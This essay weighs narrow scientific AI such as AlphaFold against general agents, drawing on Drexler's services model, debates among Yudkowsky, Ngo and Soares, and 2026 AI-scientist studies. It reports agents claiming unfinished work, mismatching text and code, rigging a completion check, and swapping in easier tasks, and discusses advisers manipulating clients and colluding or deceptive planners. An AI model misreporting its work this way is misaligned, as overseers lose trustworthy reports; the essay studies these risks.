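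Yudkowsky's test for shallowness, trying a system on something mildly outside its training data, doesn't settle the question either. A famous open conjecture is far outside the data in the sense that nobody had solved it, but it may be quite close if a solution needs only known techniques in a combination too long for people to find. Yudkowsky also foresaw that a system might have "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". It isn't clear how anyone could distinguish this from ordinary depth by looking at the system's output.

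Both men had entertained the hope of a specialised theorem-prover, which might be superhuman at mathematics and have no knowledge of anything else. Such a prover may still be possible, but the role of general-purpose models counts against this hope. When AI became very good at mathematics, the ability often came in models that can also write software and talk to people, whereas protein structure prediction had come in a separate and obviously harmless system.

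Fast, automatic checking helps to explain why progress came first in mathematics. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can check a candidate solution with very little time or computation, often as soon as another program has generated it. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This difference also limits Yudkowsky's reply about missing samples. The reply still has force where each sample requires a laboratory, but where a computer can check results, a system can produce its own training examples by trying things and keeping what passes, so a shortage of human examples need not stop it.

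Even mathematics still requires some human judgment. Torres describes an OpenAI paper on the speed of matrix multiplication in which the version written for the proof checker Lean didn't fully match the theorem stated in the paper. Lean can verify the formal statement, but a person has to check that it is the statement people care about.

### No solved examples of alignment

Soares used AlphaFold in 2025 to explain why people shouldn't count on an AI to solve alignment for them. He told Rutt that a system can learn from a million proteins with known folds and then predict "the million and first", which will be much like the others. (AlphaFold 2 had closer to 100,000.) If people had a million solutions to the alignment problem, each fairly different from the last, he thought they could probably train an AI to produce one more. But nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so there are no solutions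 to train on.

The mathematics of 2026 weakens part of this contrast. Nobody had a solved example of the generalised Riemann hypothesis either, but AI can evidently learn on problems that people have solved and apply the skill to one they haven't. Soares expects that any AI able to solve alignment would do it this way, and he worries that it might also use such deep skills for its own ends.

The more serious difference is that alignment lacks a reliable check. With enough effort, people can work out how a protein folds and know they got it right. Soares thinks they might accept a false answer about alignment and find out only when it kills them. He also said that if an AI responds that it has no idea how to solve the problem, and people train it to go ahead anyway, they are mostly training it to be wrong.

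Rutt objected that Soares was making a large jump in supposing that a system well short of superintelligence would realise it had wants of its own. Soares answered that he hadn't been imagining anything much like current language models, and that he expects drives to become more coherent as systems become more capable. AlphaFold has no bearing on that expectation. Soares's contrast is also most convincing if alignment is treated as a single problem. The field has many smaller questions with checkable answers, such as whether a monitor catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and an AI could learn from solved examples of those.

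### Papers that are actually correct

Yudkowsky also considered how he might be wrong about science. He was pretty sure he would never read a headline saying that GPT-4 had begun to produce "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct". He largely expected the same of a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture but more layers and more training. He was less certain about what people might do with shallow systems in five years' time, and couldn't absolutely rule out a scientist that thinks "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour".

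Those five years are almost over. Journal publication won't work as a test, because Yudkowsky had said earlier in the conversation that a great many published papers rearrange scientific-sounding sentences and achieve little. Ngo noticed that narrow AIs could write well-reviewed papers without contradicting this view, which made it hard to find a test whose outcome the two would predict differently.

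A benchmark from October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues), partly avoids the problem by letting working scientists set the standard. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, provided unpublished ideas for following up their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Their ideas became 15 problems, in fields from plasma physics to computational chemistry. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, the idea, and all the conditions. It could search the internet and had no time limit. About half the problems were exploratory and required the planning Yudkowsky had described, because the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question. All the experiments ran on computers.

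Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The graders failed 114 of them on integrity. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never finished. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. Six passed for GPT-5.6 Sol, a descendant of the GPT-5 that Yudkowsky had tried to imagine. OpenAI now also trains its models to reason step by step, so GPT-5.6 Sol differs from GPT-3 by much more than extra layers.

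By this standard he was right about GPT-5, but the standard is strict. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the final evaluation. A careful human team might well miss one too. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientist's success conditions, four of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed that part of the test. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, which may have raised its own score a little.

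GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the individual items on the scientists' lists but didn't complete a single whole paper to their satisfaction. This resembles the view Yudkowsky had expressed in the second conversation that science has some very shallow steps, many medium ones and a few very deep ones, and that it works only when all the pieces are there.

The abilities that AI agents still lacked in 2026 were often basic. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 papers and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned runs out of its schedule and then built its completion check from the same schedule, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done. In 34 cases the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall when it could have fixed it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues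 (2026) make a broader charge in the title of their paper, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*.

The agent gave up too early, as the effort model of discovery would predict of a poor scientist. More thinking didn't seem to make up for this, since the agent did no better on the papers where it took more steps or ran for longer. That is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's very fast, very shallow scientist, because the harder problems may have taken longer.

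A much larger study from November 2026 reports more favourable results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Torres reports that raters compared the agents' studies with recent human preprints without knowing which were which, and scored the agents higher on rigour but lower on novelty and significance.

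These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the 936 studies tested small language models, where another agent could rerun the code and check the result, and the agents had reviewers. In the benchmark, each agent worked alone towards a goal someone else had set, and in 21 of the 64 cases Lee and colleagues examined, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission. The comparison suggests that much of the dishonesty comes from missing checks, which people can supply. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found that scientists working with AI agents that audited the research records identified 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the records by hand. If that is right, the need for people to judge results, which Ngo guessed was why science is harder than mathematics, is becoming less of an obstacle in ordinary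 science.

### An experiment on diamond

The best evidence that agents can now do everything on Yudkowsky's list comes from a laboratory in Japan. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of an apparatus that measures defects in diamond. Each defect has a quantum property called spin, which microwave pulses can turn and a laser can read out. The spins all respond slightly differently to a pulse, and the apparatus measures only their average. People built the apparatus and set the safety limits, and agents did the rest. One agent acted as principal investigator, several proposed questions, and others did the calculations, experiments and management.

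The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours because they were already known, illogical, trivial or impossible to test. The proposers repeated a small set of ideas in 52 of 56 new proposals, until the manager agent noticed and banned those ideas. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The principal investigator finally picked a question that had grown out of a rejected proposal: how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the average response to any sequence of up to L pulses, when only the timing within each wave (its phase) varies?

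The proposal had shown that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements would be enough. The principal investigator proved that exactly L² + 1 are needed, which reduces 91 measurements to 10 for sequences of up to three pulses. With fewer, two different collections of spins could give the same result on every calibration measurement and still respond differently to an unmeasured sequence.

The agents then had to find an experiment that could prove them wrong by distinguishing their new law from other hypotheses. The principal investigator rejected their first design because an ordinary method of filling in gaps between measurements would have made the same predictions as the law. In the revised design, the law predicted a difference of about 39.7 thousandths of the agents' unit between certain responses, while the simpler methods predicted zero.

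The agents' first full run agreed with the law on all ten criteria they had set beforehand, but they discarded it because their control measurements had failed. They traced the failure to a signal that drifted through the morning and then jumped at 11:48, when somebody in the laboratory switched on the lights. They changed the procedure, kept the criteria and ran the experiment again for six hours. This time the controls passed, and the measured difference was 40.0 ± 0.4.

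This is a single study of one well-understood apparatus, and its main result is a theorem, so the agents were working near the mathematical end of Ngo's scale. The study also doesn't show how often such a laboratory would succeed. But AI agents came up with a hypothesis about a physical system, designed a fair test of it, and refused to accept a result that suited them. Mansouri and colleagues note that earlier robot scientists had already generated hypotheses and tested them in the laboratory, but these AI agents also proved the theorem behind their hypothesis and criticised one another's work.

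The study also bears on the two models of discovery. The proposers were quite like Ngo's players, producing many ideas that mostly came to nothing. The principal investigator and the manager, which were also language models, acted as coaches, and without their direction the proposers would have kept repeating themselves. So Ngo was right that the source of the ideas can be separated from the pursuit of the goal, and Yudkowsky was right that some part of the system still has to pursue it.

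Other laboratories report similar results. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an agent that worked with researchers and found a model of how a defect in boron nitride responds to light. The model explains the data better than the published ones. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to a robot scientist called Eve. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that Eve formed hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designed experiments and interpreted the results with minimal human help.

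Physical work remains slow. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Yudkowsky's point about expensive tests therefore still holds for much of science, whatever ideas an AI can produce.

### Agents that use AlphaFold

Some of these agents now use AlphaFold. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a team of language-model agents that set out to adapt four known nanobodies to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. One agent led the project, others played specialists such as an immunologist, and a critic looked for errors. They built a pipeline from three narrow programs. ESM scored possible mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would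 fit the virus, and Rosetta refined the result. People then made and tested the pipeline's 92 designs, a few of which had gained the ability to bind the JN.1 and KP.3 variants.

Here AlphaFold does a small and valuable part of the work, as Ngo and Yudkowsky said it does. The agents chose which tools to use and in what order. They didn't need a new concept, because biologists already knew what nanobodies were for and had four to start from.

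In later work, the agents do more of the reasoning about each target. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 compiled a research dossier on each of 20 target proteins and wrote 200 specifications per target for molecules that should bind to it. Specialised design programs then turned these specifications into structures. The more of the requested properties a design program could accept, the better its designs scored, although the scores came from other programs, not laboratory tests.

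*VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested many models at this kind of work and compared the better ones with the weaker ones. Both groups chose much the same tools, but the better models were better at keeping track of the molecule they were designing and at checking that it met the requirements before they submitted it. For example, when the task was to design a molecule that touches at least half of a given list of positions on a target, DeepSeek's V4 Pro passed and a Qwen model failed. Weak checking was also the most common fault that Lee and colleagues found, so it seems to hold agents back whether or not they have a narrow tool.

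Ngo imagined people combining narrow systems in clever ways. People now do this, but general-purpose models also do some of the combining. AlphaFold itself is as safe as before when one of these models uses it. It is unclear whether the model is safe, since it may know a great deal about people and computers as well as proteins.

### Are the ideas new?

The evidence agrees most with Yudkowsky on novelty. Raters in the 936-agent study gave the agents lower marks for novelty, and the diamond agents' proposers kept returning to the same ideas until a manager stopped them.

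*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports the largest survey on the question. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from those preprints, and 6,749 replied. Models without step-by-step reasoning kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models ranged more widely. None of them spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect doesn't exist), which human scientists do more freely. An earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite found that language models' ideas seemed novel on paper, but most of that novelty disappeared once people carried them out.

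The survey has a weakness as a measure of invention, because the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. They might have given a really new concept a low rating if a model had offered one. The survey also asked for ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, where nobody can easily check a wild suggestion.

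Yudkowsky was asking for abstract concepts that change which questions people can ask, as the theory of heat did. Such concepts are rarer than novel hypotheses. The diamond agents' law is new and exact, but physicists already had every concept in it. If any result does contain such a new concept, it is most likely to be one of the proofs that mathematicians are still trying to understand.

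## Do such results support building AI as a collection of services?

Results like AlphaFold support part of the case for building AI as a collection of services. This approach requires many systems that are as capable as AlphaFold and keep to their tasks as strictly. The services must also together be as capable as a general intelligence, and AlphaFold doesn't show that they can be.

Drexler made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had circulated its text as a series of documents between December 2016 and November 2018. AlphaFold 2 came about two years after the last of these, so it can serve as a partial test of his predictions.

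### General intelligence without a general agent

Drexler was responding to a view of advanced AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made familiar, that a single agent would improve itself until it was far more capable than humanity and then pursue whatever goal it had. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems. Researchers pick a problem, decide which kinds of solution to search through, define a score and run an optimisation. He calls the resulting system a service. Shah (2019), in a summary of Drexler's report, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

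Drexler's main example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation and is then finished. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Drexler thinks heavy optimisation would make it more focused, because computation spent on anything else uses resources without improving the translation. He also appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it could equally have a small, short-term goal, in which case it would gain nothing by hoarding resources or protecting itself.

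Drexler calls the full model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It is comprehensive because making new services is a task that services can do. He reasons that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Progress might become very fast, but no system would have to rewrite itself. Some services would find better algorithms and training methods, others would use these to build products, and the products would stay fixed until somebody upgraded them. He says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

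He pictures services as tiles covering a space of tasks. Similar tasks lie close together, a broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. He suggests that software could find the right tile by representing tasks and services as vectors (long lists of numbers), as neural networks often do. The cosine similarity of a task vector t and a service vector s is t·s divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, and in a space with many dimensions it is close to 0 for most random pairs. The software would pick the service whose vector is most similar to the task's. If none is similar enough, the task is in a gap, and a slower service would train a new system to fill it. Still broader and more resource-intensive services, which do AI research, would back up that service.

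In Drexler's account, agents are an optional product of AI services. Some services would be agents with limited tasks, and anyone who wanted a dangerous general agent could use the services to build one. Drexler expected people to build such agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He argued that nobody would need one to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that people would already have superhuman help with security when one appeared. He also warned that services could help criminals and make products more addictive.

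### AlphaFold as one tile

AlphaFold 2 closely fits the definition of a service because it does one bounded job, which no person can do unaided, and then stops. DeepMind fixed its parameters after training, so it doesn't learn from use.

However, Drexler's most careful critics had already accepted that such services would exist. Shah expected to see CAIS before any general agent. Ngo, who also commented on the report in January 2019, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman general intelligence was built. Because both sides expected systems like AlphaFold, it is weak evidence for either.

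AlphaFold also leaves Drexler's bolder claims untested. He says a service can have broad knowledge of the world, including people, and still do only its task. AlphaFold is safe partly because it has no knowledge of people, so its record is little evidence about the safety of a translator trained on a vast range of text. It also doesn't show that services can build and improve other services, since people at DeepMind built and improved it.

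The case for building AI as a collection of services also depends on how many tasks suit a service. Protein structure prediction was an unusually good candidate because it had an archive of known answers and predictions could be scored automatically. A hundred more successes with equally good data would show that many such tasks exist, but they would reveal little about the tasks those services don't cover.

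### Splitting up a drug project

Drexler used medicine to show how services might share a very large job. An early draft of Soares's paper "The Value Learning Problem" described a superintelligence told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Those instructions would not stop it from stealing resources, covering the planet in robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler replied that developers would be unlikely to treat cancer research as one task for one machine. It consists of many different jobs, and laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee several of them, including clinical work.

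An invented example shows roughly how Drexler's report divides the work. A charity wants a pill against a parasite, and its scientists decide to block an enzyme that they think the parasite can't live without. A language service discusses the aim with them and turns it into a specification. The molecule must bind to the parasite's enzyme, leave a similar human enzyme alone and survive the stomach. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of both enzymes. A generator proposes 100,000 molecules that might fit, and a scoring service estimates how tightly each would bind to both enzymes. Another service, from a different developer, checks the best candidates for signs that they are poisonous. Chemists choose 50 of the remaining molecules, a laboratory makes them, and six block the parasite's enzyme. The generator uses these results to propose better versions. Eventually the charity asks a regulator for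 permission to try one on volunteers.

None of these services has the task of curing the disease. AlphaFold was trained to predict atomic positions accurately, and the generator was trained to propose good candidate molecules. Neither could do its task better by kidnapping anyone. The team can also limit the information each service receives. For example, AlphaFold's input doesn't need to include who will take the pill. The loop of proposing and testing does select molecules for their effects, but only for a few effects that people specified.

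The tasks are harder to keep separate when the project goes wrong. Suppose all six molecules block the enzyme in a test tube but none of them cures an infected mouse. Perhaps they never reach the parasite, or the parasite has a second enzyme that does the same job, or mice are a poor guide to people. Somebody has to weigh these explanations, choose an experiment to distinguish them, and decide whether to give up on the enzyme. An AI that did this would need to know about chemistry, parasites, mice and budgets, and its developers would probably judge it by whether the project succeeded. Drexler includes project management and resource allocation among the jobs that AI could automate. Much of the criticism of his model applies to a service like this one, though very little applies to AlphaFold.

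### What Drexler has written since

Drexler has written about AlphaFold, but mainly as someone interested in nanotechnology, and he didn't offer it as evidence for the services model. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, which cites research from 2024, he recalled arguing in 1981 that designed proteins would open a path to nanotechnology. Protein design then proved very difficult for forty years. With AlphaFold and newer programs that generate proteins, he wrote, "this long-standing obstacle has melted away". He still expected the path to take several further generations of materials and devices. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario began in a similar place but moved much faster. Drexler told readers they could largely set the subject aside when considering his wider argument about AI.

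He came closer in 2023, when he reviewed the 2019 report in light of large language models. He listed protein prediction and design among the services that he expected to keep expanding alongside those models, so he evidently counts AlphaFold-style systems as services, but he mentioned them only in passing. He focused on the language models because they had surprised him. He had imagined specialised systems doing specialised jobs, and now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

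Drexler thought his model still held despite this surprise, because developers continue to adapt general models to particular roles with further training and instructions. But he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that a single agent with every ability would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed.

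*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, makes a similar criticism. It says the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. AlphaFold fits that impression better than most AI people now use.

Drexler's more recent articles put less weight on narrow systems and more on how people organise AI. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he describes models that direct other, specialised models, and says that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which had appeared by January 2026, sums up two years of his articles. It calls AI "a resource, not a thing" and says that development has kept moving in the direction he described. His evidence is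 the spread of compound systems, which combine several components, and he doesn't mention AlphaFold. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

A compound system, such as a team of AI agents, may consist of one general-purpose model in several roles, with a few tools such as AlphaFold attached. Drexler is right that people often find it useful to divide work this way. But the team's breadth comes mostly from the general-purpose model, so its success doesn't show that narrow abilities can add up to a general one. A team made only of systems like AlphaFold would be a much better test, but it would get stuck as soon as an experiment failed, for example if treated mice didn't recover.

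### Can the work be divided?

Ngo objected in 2019 that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts, and he used his own essay replying to Drexler as the example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how one service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay. He also noted that people reuse most of the same mental abilities from task to task, so merging services that need similar abilities might be more efficient.

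Ngo had no objection to an AI made of modules, but he doubted that the best modules would have roles that people had specified or could even understand, because training can often find a better way to divide the work. He thought this left Drexler with a dilemma, since more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

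Shah reached a similar view from the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task end to end had overtaken systems built from separately designed parts. He likewise expected that, for any particular task, a structured collection of services would come first, since it needs less computing power, and that a more integrated system would gradually replace it. He therefore disagreed with Drexler mostly about how long the services would last.

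Drexler answered by email, and Shah posted extracts with his permission. Drexler thought the belief that agents are naturally more integrated or efficient came from "an illusion of simplicity". A general agent that develops drugs still has to predict structures, propose molecules and plan tests, and hiding these activities inside one system doesn't make them easier. In the report he had accepted end-to-end training for bounded tasks, but maintained that broad ability is best built by combining focused skills.

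AlphaFold is consistent with both views. DeepMind trained the network as a whole, so integration worked very well within the task. But the result did not require merging protein prediction with translation or chess. Drexler's reply is convincing for tasks like these, which exchange simple inputs and outputs. It is less convincing for the manager of the drug project, who may have to connect an odd result in a mouse with a detail of the chemistry and a remark in an old paper. If a different service handled each of these, somebody would need to know in advance which details to pass on.

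One reader of Shah's summary suggested a middle course in which several services, such as a translator and a keyboard's spelling corrector, would share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah agreed that there was a range of possibilities between separate services and a fully integrated system, though he expected the shared model to become harder for people to interpret. Today's foundation models are closer to this suggestion than to either Drexler's tiles or Bostrom's single agent.

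Scott Alexander, who writes about science and AI, gave the report a sympathetic reading in *Book Review* (2019). He compared services to the machines that replaced different abilities of the body. A body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. In the same way, he wrote, nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. This comparison now looks dated, since one general-purpose model can help with both.

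Alexander also had three doubts, which have held up better. One was that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have too few past examples to train on, and that people do them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that an AI would need broad knowledge for these tasks, and perhaps the ability to learn as it went along, but said it could still be a service. AlphaFold doesn't help settle this, because it had plenty of examples to train on.

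He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, if AIs have to learn broad reasoning by practising in simulated worlds. Language models support Drexler on this point because, as he observed in 2023, they learned a great deal about the world with little or no practice at acting in it. But developers have since trained many of them to carry out tasks, so the models people use today support his view less clearly.

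Alexander still had a doubt about attention. People constantly decide what to look at next, such as which book to read or which part of a problem to try first, and he asked whether a mind that can't do this will eventually fall behind. AlphaFold doesn't need to make such choices because a standard database search supplies its evidence, but the drug project's manager does, since most of the job is choosing the next experiment. Alexander came to no firm conclusion about the services model as a whole.

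### When the services are joined up

A collection of services might behave like an agent even if every service is bounded. Drexler replies that a group of rational agents need not itself be rational in the standard sense, which requires choices consistent enough that the chooser acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single score can represent the group's preferences.

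This proves that a collection of services doesn't have to be an agent, but it leaves open whether some will be. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, and he wanted researchers to study how connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

Ngo thought such behaviour was most likely to appear in the service that coordinates the others. That service would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a complicated plan for a long time, so it would be much harder to keep bounded than an ordinary service. He guessed that Drexler would split the coordinator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the work can be divided. In the drug project, the coordinator would have to keep working for years despite repeated failures, whereas AlphaFold finishes in minutes.

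Soares has argued more generally, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that systems able to complete long and difficult tasks will tend to behave as if they want things. One reader objected that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to do it. The reply was that this changes the question, which was whether a system can do such work "without wanting anything at all". A coordinator could cause trouble without wanting anything sinister. If it kept finding ways around whatever delayed the drug, it might treat a cautious regulator as another delay to get around.

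In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, asked why somebody couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the combination as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, its aim would depend on what people asked for, and they could read each plan before the system acted on it.

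Dai thought the danger would remain, because a bounded planner asked to cure cancer could still return a plan that involved causing human extinction and deceiving anyone likely to object. A developer in a hurry might also leave out the step that makes plans readable to people. Shah replied that the harmful subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the service. He thought this would be easier to deal with but admitted he couldn't really say why. He agreed with Dai that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Ngo and Yudkowsky had much the same argument in 2021 about an AI that only writes its plans down.

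Drexler does have a precise answer to one part of the problem, the risk that an adviser will manipulate the people it advises. Suppose a client follows the advice with probability p, and the outcome is worth V if they follow it and W if they don't. If developers train the adviser on overall results, its expected score is pV + (1 − p)W. When V is greater than W, the adviser can raise this score by making its advice more persuasive, which raises p. If developers instead score it only on what happens when clients follow the advice, its expected score is V, and it gains nothing by being persuasive.

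This is a good solution to manipulation, but it doesn't make the advice good. A service that plans drug trials might get a high V by choosing patients who would have recovered anyway. Drexler says that avoiding such perverse options depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment. So people still need a reliable way to spot a bad plan, and Dai worried that they might not have one.

Drexler wants other services to provide much of this scrutiny. Rival planners would propose alternatives, critics would look for flaws, and people would choose. Separate services would carry out limited tasks while others watched for problems. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he compares this arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no single person understood everything. He doesn't expect the services to collude, because they would have opposing roles, different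 training and limited ways to communicate. He writes that "trustworthiness emerges from task and governance structures".

The AI agents in the diamond experiment worked in a similar way, and their internal critic rejected a badly designed test. But this safeguard is weaker when the planner and the critic are copies of one general model, because both could miss the same flaw without colluding. Different systems, such as AlphaFold and a separately developed toxicity checker, have this problem to a lesser degree. This advantage of narrow services is greatest for technical questions and smallest for the broad judgements that Dai was worried about.

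Peter McCluskey, whose *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) was broadly favourable to the report, found it hard to model how CAIS would handle the cancer example. In the discussion under Shah's summary, he first suggested that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software. After rereading the report, he thought Drexler would let senior decision-makers use a planning service powerful enough to be dangerous, and that they would probably restrict other people's access to it. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations will develop such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI, which McCluskey found plausible but called one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

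Drexler's plan for defending the world against dangerous agents depends on a similar head start, in which people would use superhuman services to prepare defences before any such agent existed. Dai asked why nobody would build an agent out of the services as soon as they became available. The best reason Dai could find in the report was Drexler's belief that general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. In 2023 Drexler conceded that such agents might be easier to reach, which makes a long head start less likely. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli describes a transition at Google DeepMind and elsewhere from systems like AlphaFold to open-ended agents that generate hypotheses. AlphaFold did arrive several years before those agents, as Drexler's order of events requires, but predicting protein structures does little to help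 people contain a dangerous agent.

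## Will narrow scientific tools be used in place of general agents?

Narrow scientific tools probably won't be used in place of general agents unless governments restrict the agents, because the leading AI companies are already building agents and have strong commercial reasons to continue. AlphaFold is evidence that tools could supply part of what people hope to get from agents if people decided to stop at tools. It doesn't show that developers will make that choice, and the company that built AlphaFold is also building agents.

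### The case for stopping at tools

Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. In a talk in Lisbon in November 2024, he urged people to build "tool AI", roughly AI that does limited jobs for people and pursues no goals of its own. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he said such AI could bring about an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

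Aguirre (2025), the institute's chief executive, makes the argument at much greater length in *Keep the Future Human*. He traces the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (by which he means competence at cognitive tasks). A system that matches or exceeds the best humans on all three could replace people wholesale, and he thinks nobody could control it. A system that lacks one of them is easier to manage. For instance, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and society already regulates cars.

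Aguirre mentions AlphaFold only briefly, as an example of narrow AI. He says in a note that it used only a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which supports his claim that some of the most capable AI systems are specialised and fairly cheap to train. He argues that physics doesn't need an AI physicist because it already has human ones, and that the way to speed up medicine is to give biologists and chemists powerful tools.

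He admits that people would wait longer for cures this way, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth it because humanity can still build AGI later, when it knows how to do so safely, and everyone except those who die in the meantime will share the benefits.

AlphaFold matters to the policy argument because the more that tools can do, the less people lose by waiting for AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that a safe version would take ten years longer to build than an unsafe one. Waiting would then mean 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4% of the people now alive. Even if only people now alive count, waiting is the better choice as long as it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. If tools alone could prevent half of those 300 million deaths, that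 threshold would fall to about 2 points.

The tools Aguirre wants go well beyond AlphaFold. His definition of tool AI combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI at about the human level, under guaranteed human control. It includes coding assistants, research assistants and general systems that answer questions but cannot act. He also likes the idea of composite systems made of parts people can monitor, and cites Drexler's services model as one version. AlphaFold's record is evidence only about the narrow systems in this definition.

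Aguirre's example of self-driving cars suggests why the other ingredients matter. Driving looks narrow, and a fairly small system can do it reasonably well, but he notes that driving as reliably as people demand takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Many jobs in medicine are probably more like driving than like predicting protein structures. He also concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

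### What AlphaFold has changed so far

AlphaFold has so far most clearly affected biology, and its effect on patients is much harder to measure. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues reported confident predictions for 58% of the residues in human proteins, compared with the 17% that experiments had covered. DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, covering most of the sequences biologists had catalogued.

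These figures count predictions and don't measure how much researchers used them. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, linked the use of AlphaFold 2 with an increase of over 40% in the number of new experimental structures that researchers submitted. This is a large increase for one program. It is also slightly surprising, since good predictions might have made experiments seem unnecessary, though a predicted structure often helps experimenters interpret their own data. Some of the increase may arise because productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early.

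A 40% increase in structures does not imply a similar increase in medicines, because finding a structure is only one step in developing a drug. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years from the first idea to approval, and working out the shape of its target takes one of them. A tool that does this step instantly shortens the project to eleven years, a saving of about 8%. In general, if a step takes a fraction f of the total time and a tool makes that step s times faster, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s of its former time, which never falls below 1 − f however large s becomes.

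A structure could also help chemists find better molecules, a benefit the formula leaves out. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved. If better molecules raised the success rate from 10% to 12%, the same number of trials would produce a fifth more drugs. But candidates often fail because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help patients, and chemists can't learn that from a structure alone, however accurate it is.

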